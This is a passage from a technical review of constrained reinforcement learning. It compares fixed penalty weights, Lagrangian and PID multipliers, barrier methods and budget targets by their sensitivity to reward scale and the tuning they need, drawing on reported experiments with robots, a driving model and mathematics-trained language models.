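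One set of values (τ = 1, β = 0.1 and a cap of 10) worked in every task Yu and colleagues tried, including robots whose unconstrained returns ranged from about 120 to 6,900. The multiplier came close to its cap only on Swimmer, the robot with the lowest return, and only in 2.4% of updates. This is encouraging, but the size of the return does not determine the best multiplier, and none of these runs rescaled the rewards of a single task. The researchers tried larger values of β on one robot, which roughly corresponds to smaller rewards, but not smaller values, which would correspond to larger rewards and a weaker penalty.

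*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends PID control with a controller that estimates how noise and changes in the policy are affecting the cost, then corrects for them. It also tightens the budget gradually, starting from the agent's initial cost. When PPO trained a simulated racing car to drive to goals, the agent spent 47% of training over budget with this method, compared with 72% with PID control and 81% with the ordinary update.

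One of this controller's gains adjusts itself during training using only costs. The same cost history therefore produces the same multiplier at any reward scale, even though λ* changes with that scale. The adjustment might compensate for part of the difference, since larger rewards would also change how the cost evolves. The main experiments compare tasks and algorithms, so they do not show how much it compensates.

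*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. It adds a squared penalty, whose strength is also the multiplier's step size. While violations remain too large, the algorithm keeps multiplying this strength by a fixed factor, up to a maximum. If the factor were 2, a tenfold increase in rewards would require only three or four more doublings, whereas an ordinary multiplier would need about ten times as many updates. The maximum is fixed, though, so it has to be set higher when rewards are larger.

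*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest to removing the dependence on reward scale. Its method, A-GRPO, controls a hybrid vehicle that must end a trip with its battery near a target charge. A-GRPO standardises the returns of a group of simulated trips before subtracting a penalty from the trips that miss the target. If too few trips succeed, it multiplies the penalty's weight by a factor above 1, and otherwise by a factor below 1, within fixed limits.

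Since the returns are already standardised, their original scale hardly affects how large this weight must be. Rownak and colleagues prove that successful trips have a higher average advantage than failed ones if the weight exceeds 2M/m, where M is the largest standardised advantage and m is the smallest miss, measured relative to the permitted error. In a group of 16 trips, M is at most √15, so a weight of 7.8 is enough if every failed trip misses by at least the permitted error. A miss of only a hundredth of that size could require a weight of about 775, an increase that depends on the units and size of the miss, not on the reward.

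A-GRPO also subtracts an ordinary capped multiplier and some fixed penalties from the reward before standardising it, and these still depend on reward scale. In tests on trips of 3,605 steps, it met the battery target in 75.4% of cases on average, versus 27.4% for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. Removing either the ranking penalty or the multiplier made the results worse, so the ranking penalty, which does not depend on reward scale, was not enough by itself.

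### Budget methods without a learned multiplier

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017) looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current one and approximately meet the budget. Multiplying every return by ten doesn't change which policy that is, and CPO doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so reward scale doesn't affect the policy update itself. But the update is more complicated, and Stooke and colleagues note that simpler Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in Safety Gym.

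Barrier methods add a term to the objective that falls steeply as the cost J_C approaches the budget d, such as μ log(d − J_C) with a fixed strength μ. Suppose the delivery robot mixes the slow and middle routes, so that each contact adds 3 to its return. The best mixture then stays μ/3 contacts under budget. With μ = 0.1, the robot averages 0.97 contacts. If rewards are ten times smaller, the gap grows tenfold, so the robot averages only 0.67 contacts and its return falls from 7.9 to 7 in the original units. If rewards are larger, the robot moves closer to the budget without exceeding it. A wrong scale can therefore make the robot too cautious but not unsafe, provided that it starts under budget and measures its cost accurately.

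Penalized PPO uses a fixed coefficient to penalise only the cost above the budget. In theory, the coefficient must be large enough, and the minimum would grow with the rewards if the algorithm didn't standardise its advantages.

State augmentation adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations and changes the reward once the budget runs out. If that change is a fixed penalty, larger rewards can outweigh it. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, one such method, Sauté, had an average cost of 424 against a budget of 50 on the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, while earning almost as much reward as an agent with no constraint. Too small a penalty could explain this result, but the comparison does not test this.

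Reward scale can also affect training through the networks that predict returns. Making rewards ten times larger makes the squared prediction errors about a hundred times larger. If the same network also chooses actions, these errors can dominate its training unless the software rescales them. Stooke and colleagues used a shared network of this kind, and their training curves still stayed nearly identical across reward scales. Other software may not produce the same result, even if its policy update doesn't depend on reward scale.

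## How much tuning each approach needs

A fixed penalty weight is a single number to tune, while a budget method has at least three: the budget, the multiplier's starting value and its step size. Many implementations also add a cap. A budget method can still take less tuning, because the designer can choose the budget without training anything and many different step sizes lead to the same final policy.

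### Counting the settings

The table covers a task with one cost. The fourth column shows what the designer must do to get the same result after multiplying every reward by *a*.

| Approach | Settings | What the designer needs to know | Rewards × a | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | λ | The results of trial runs | Multiply λ by a | Search again |
| Ordinary multiplier | Budget; step size, starting value, cap | The acceptable cost; step sizes that worked on similar tasks | Keep the budget, multiply the rest by a | Check that the budget is achievable; the rest may still work |
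| PID multiplier | Budget; three gains, starting value, cap, smoothing | The acceptable cost; the results of trial runs | Keep the budget and smoothing, multiply the rest by a | Check the budget; the gains may need retuning |
| PID multiplier with a rescaled cost gradient | The same, plus smoothing for the gradient ratio | The same | Keep everything | The same |

Only the budget is itself a requirement. The designer has to find values for the weight, step size and gains that meet a requirement.

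A workable step size is usually easier to find than a workable weight. For the delivery robot, the weight must lie between 2/3 and 3, so the highest workable value is 4.5 times the lowest. If the robot instead has a budget of one contact, its multiplier starts at zero, and it finds the best route before each update, any step size below 1 eventually brings it to the middle route. Step sizes from 0.0035 to 1 do so within 64 updates, and the highest of these is nearly 300 times the lowest.

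The same step size can also work at several reward scales. With a step size of 0.05, the robot settles on the middle route after 5 updates with the original rewards, after 1 update if they are ten times smaller, and after 45 if they are ten times larger. No fixed weight works at more than one of these scales. However, the larger rewards lead to more contacts during training. In a real task, noisy cost measurements and unfinished learning also narrow the range of good step sizes.

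### One step size against 25 weights

Spoor and colleagues did 250 runs per task to test 25 fixed weights. They also trained ten agents on each of the four navigation tasks with an ordinary multiplier, using the same step size (0.035) and starting value (0.001) in every task. On Circle and Goal, these agents finished with about the same return and cost as agents trained with the best fixed weight. On Button and Push, they earned higher returns.

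Agents trained with the best weight from the start were cautious, and their returns rose gradually. Agents whose multiplier started near zero first learned to earn reward at a high cost, and the rising multiplier then brought the cost down to the limit. This fits Tessler and colleagues' suggestion that a large early penalty can leave an agent stuck with a poor policy. Raising a penalty weight on a fixed schedule might give the same benefit, but the experiment did not include this. The agents had not finished learning on Push, so more training might have shrunk the difference there.

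The fixed weights received much more tuning than the multiplier, which makes the multiplier's results more impressive. But a designer would need far fewer than 250 runs to find one good weight. If cost falls steadily as the weight rises, the designer can start with a range of 0 to 8, train an agent at 4, and then try 2 if the cost was under the limit or 6 if it was over. Five such runs narrow the range to a width of 0.25. The designer would need to repeat some runs because results vary randomly, and would have to search again for each new task. Realistically, then, a fixed weight might take perhaps five to twenty runs per task, and a multiplier one to a few.

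Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with a multiplier at six cost limits from 10 to 200, and in all four tasks the cost approached the limit they set. With fixed weights, each new limit requires a new weight, but a designer who already has the full chart can read that weight off it without further training. Making the chart is therefore reasonable for someone who expects to try many limits on one task. It helps little when the agent has to move between tasks, because the best weight was different in each one.

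### Choosing a controller's gains

PID control adds at most two gains to the ordinary update. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues ran the first large test of how carefully a designer must choose them. They varied the integral gain K_I, which acts as the ordinary step size, in four Safety Gym tasks with cost limits between 25 and 200. At each value, they tried a proportional gain K_P of 0 (no proportional control), 0.25, and 1. They averaged four runs per setting and measured safety by adding up the cost above the limit throughout training.

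Adding proportional control made it much easier to find a K_I that damped the swings in cost without lowering the return. In a task where a four-legged robot walks to a series of goals, most of the swings disappeared at any K_I above 0.0001 and returns stayed fairly high at any K_I below 0.1, which left a thousandfold range of suitable values. In all four tasks, proportional control also reduced the total excess cost for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and proportional control made little difference.

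Both versions went through the same sweep of K_I, so neither had an advantage in how that setting was tuned. The designer must also choose K_P, but both tested values helped. Stooke and colleagues tuned their controllers by hand and presented this as evidence that the method is easy to use. Their implementation also had less visible settings, including the amount of smoothing for the proportional and derivative terms and the number of updates over which to measure a rise in cost.

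Later results were less encouraging. Spoor and colleagues tried one controller on their four navigation tasks, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The table compares it with the ordinary update. The violation rate is the share of training steps over the limit, counted from when the agent first reached it.

| Task | Violation rate, ordinary | Violation rate, PI | Best return, ordinary | Best return, PI |
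|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.76 | None within the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The controller did better on Circle and Push, slightly worse on Button, and failed on Goal. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a plug-and-play substitute for the ordinary update and that it partly replaces one stability problem with another.

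The gains probably explain much of this. K_I was 350 times smaller than the step size of the ordinary update. If an agent exceeds the limit by 30, a K_I of 0.0001 adds 0.003 to the multiplier per update. On Goal, 15 of the 25 fixed weights in the chart were 4 or higher, which suggests the task needs a large multiplier. At that rate, the multiplier would take more than 1,300 updates to reach 4, or about 27 million training steps at one update per 20,000 steps.

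The proportional term could not make up for this. When K_P equals K_I, the proportional term is as large as one update's addition to the integral term, so it soon becomes negligible. In the reward-scale test by Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, K_P was 100 times K_I. The controller in the newer experiment was therefore close to an ordinary multiplier with a very small step size. Its low violation rates on Circle and Push may also understate its violations, because the measure excludes the time before an agent first reaches the limit, and a slow multiplier prolongs that time.

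*CSPO* makes a wider comparison, of 12 algorithms on nine tasks, and its results are similarly uneven. PID control earned at least as much as the ordinary multiplier on all five locomotion tasks, where robots run or swim under a speed limit, but much less on the four navigation tasks. Its average return was 6.36 on PointGoal and 6.23 on CarGoal, against 21.78 and 27.70 for the ordinary multiplier, with all costs close to the limit of 25. PID control did well on PointGoal in the 2020 experiments, where the researchers had tuned the gains by hand, so unsuitable gains are a more likely explanation than a weakness of PID control on navigation tasks.

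Ordinary multipliers also need tuning. *CSPO* tested four starting values and four step sizes for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. High starting values often made the agent too cautious, while low ones could leave it over budget for long periods, and the step size affected how much the cost fluctuated. The paper's method adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over budget, and makes it stronger where changes to the policy have little effect on cost. With this correction, starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results, although 0.1 still left part of the budget unused.

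The correction has its own setting, α, which is the share of the excess cost that each update is meant to remove. The researchers used 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so their method is less sensitive to the multiplier's settings but adds a setting that they chose by task type. Choosing α this way also gave their method an advantage in the comparison, unless they tuned the other algorithms by task type too.

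They suggest calculating α during training instead, as the excess cost divided by the budget, up to a maximum of 1. An agent with a cost of 30 and a budget of 25 would have an α of 0.2. This version controlled costs about as well as the fixed values, but it did not consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned α. It is still a sensible default for a designer without the resources to tune α.

### Three rules for a driving model

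Searching for weights is much harder with several costs, because the right weight for one depends on the others. Trying every combination of five values for each of three weights takes 125 training runs. With budgets, the designer sets three limits, each meaningful on its own, and the algorithm adjusts the three multipliers together.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two approaches in their driving experiment, where a model with three billion parameters plans a car's path from camera images. The model had to obey three rules, on collisions, the drivable area and direction, and also make progress, keep its lane and drive comfortably. The researchers tried two sets of fixed weights. The first gave 0.25 to each of the three rules and to the combined driving reward. The second, which they call informed weights, was based on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. It had left the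 drivable area in 21% of real scenes, far more often than it broke the other rules, so they gave staying in the drivable area a weight of 0.8. Collisions got 0.1, and direction and the driving reward got 0.05 each.

The budget version needed no such analysis and used the same target of 99% compliance for all three rules. The table shows results on a set of difficult test scenes. All three trained models used separate standardisation of the reward and costs. The overall score is zero for any scene where the car breaks a rule, and otherwise reflects progress, comfort and similar qualities.

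| Model | Stays in drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Informed weights | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| 99% targets | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training with either set of fixed weights made the model worse overall. It made more progress along the route but broke the rules more often. The informed weights made the decline smaller but did not prevent it, even though the drivable area had 16 times the weight of the driving reward. With the 99% targets, the model made somewhat less progress but scored higher than before training. PPO with a multiplier and the same targets also did well, scoring 0.737 and 0.536 overall, so the benefit was not limited to one training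 algorithm.

The researchers also tried training GRPO directly on the overall score, which requires neither weights nor targets. This model scored 0.612 in real scenes and 0.381 in synthetic ones, again worse than before training. They attribute this to a single violation reducing the whole reward to zero, which leaves the model with little information about how to improve.

The experiment compared one budget target, repeated three times, with two reasonable guesses at the weights, without systematically searching for better values of either. Better weights probably exist, since the multipliers that the budget version learned are weights, and a careful search might have found a set that came close. But each training run took nearly 20 hours on eight high-end GPUs, so 125 runs would have taken more than three months on the same machine. The results therefore show that budgets are the better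 choice when a designer can do only a few training runs, but not that budgets beat well-tuned weights.

In the same experiments, the results also depended on normalisation. Switching from separate to joint standardisation lowered the overall score in real scenes from 0.623 to 0.463 with the informed weights, but only from 0.774 to 0.743 with the 99% targets. In synthetic scenes, the score fell more with the targets (from 0.516 to 0.436) than with the weights (from 0.385 to 0.350). A budget can therefore reduce the need to retune after a change of normalisation, but it does not remove it.

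### When the target needs tuning too

In the driving experiment, the researchers could set a plausible requirement of 99% in advance. In their mathematics experiment, they trained language models of three sizes on school-level word problems. They rewarded short answers and also required answers to be correct, follow a set format and end in a whole number. They set the format and whole-number targets at 99% for every model, but the correctness target was 75%, 90% or 95% depending on the model's size, because a target that is too high for a small model makes the problem infeasible.

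The table compares the results on test problems with those of GDPO, which combines the same four signals using weights instead of targets.

| Parameters | Correctness target | Correct, with targets | Correct, GDPO | Tokens per answer, with targets | Tokens per answer, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 293 | 297 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 350 | 330 |
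| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 257 | 127 |

The models trained with targets were more accurate at every size. At 1.5 billion parameters, their answers were also about as short as GDPO's. At 7 billion, GDPO's answers were half as long and much less accurate, which may reflect a different trade-off between length and accuracy that a higher weight on correctness could have shifted. Girgis and colleagues chose the correctness target separately for each model size but describe no similar search for GDPO's weights, so the tuning favoured the targets.

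All the models met their targets on the training problems but fell 4 to 10 percentage points short on the test problems. A designer who needs 90% accuracy in use would therefore have to set a higher target in training, and would need a trial run to know how much higher.

The correctness targets work more like tuned settings than requirements. Nobody needs a small model to be right exactly 75% of the time, and the researchers picked that number to suit what the model could achieve. Picking a target therefore takes some knowledge of the model, much as choosing a weight takes knowledge of the task. However, a target's effect is easy to check. If the model reaches 75% in training and the designer wants more, the designer can raise the target and know roughly what will happen.

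The multiplier's settings also changed between experiments. Its learning rate was 0.01 in the lava grid and 0.0001 in the mathematics task. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing achievable targets is still an unsolved problem, and that one infeasible target can stop progress on all the others. They suggest starting with easy targets and tightening them during training, which would mean choosing a schedule as well.

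### Setting the cap from a sweep

A designer who does not know the highest useful penalty can look for it by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this for agents that first learn from recordings of another agent's behaviour, then adapt to new tasks without changes to their neural networks. During use, the algorithm makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and the multiplier λ sets the strength of this effect. λ starts at zero and changes after each episode according to how far the cost was from the budget.

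The researchers tested eight fixed values of λ on training tasks and set the cap at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned at λ = 0. They chose the step size once, in a grid world called DarkRoom, and set it equal to the cap in every other environment.

They also compared the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one from the same sweep. They chose the fixed multiplier by a stricter rule, taking the value with the fewest violations among those whose return was not clearly lower than at λ = 0. No value met this rule in CarGoal, so they used the closest, 0.3.

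| Environment | Cap | Fixed λ | Episodes over budget, adjustable | Episodes over budget, fixed | Return, adjustable | Return, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 18.0% | 19.0% | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 16.4% | 18.7% | 0.461 | 0.484 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 15.8% | 18.0% | 218.5 | 220.8 |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 18.4% | 17.4% | 286.4 | 274.4 |

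This is the most evenly tuned of these comparisons, because both multipliers came from the same eight-value sweep. The differences in results are small. The adjustable multiplier led to fewer violations in three environments, the same number in PointGoal and more in Ant. Some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the adjustment, because its average peak was higher than the fixed value in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah. The researchers did not test a fixed multiplier of the same average size.

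The adjustable multiplier did not reduce tuning here, because setting its cap required the sweep. But the sweep took little compute, because changing λ did not require retraining the agent. For an algorithm that uses the multiplier during training, testing eight values would take eight training runs, so setting the cap from a rough upper bound on the best weight would take less compute.

The caps differ by a factor of 30 even though this method removes the usual differences in units. It divides predicted costs by their standard deviation and weighs them against action probabilities instead of rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change the formula for choosing an action. The differences between the caps must come from the tasks and the trained agents, for example from how much return an agent loses when it avoids costly actions.
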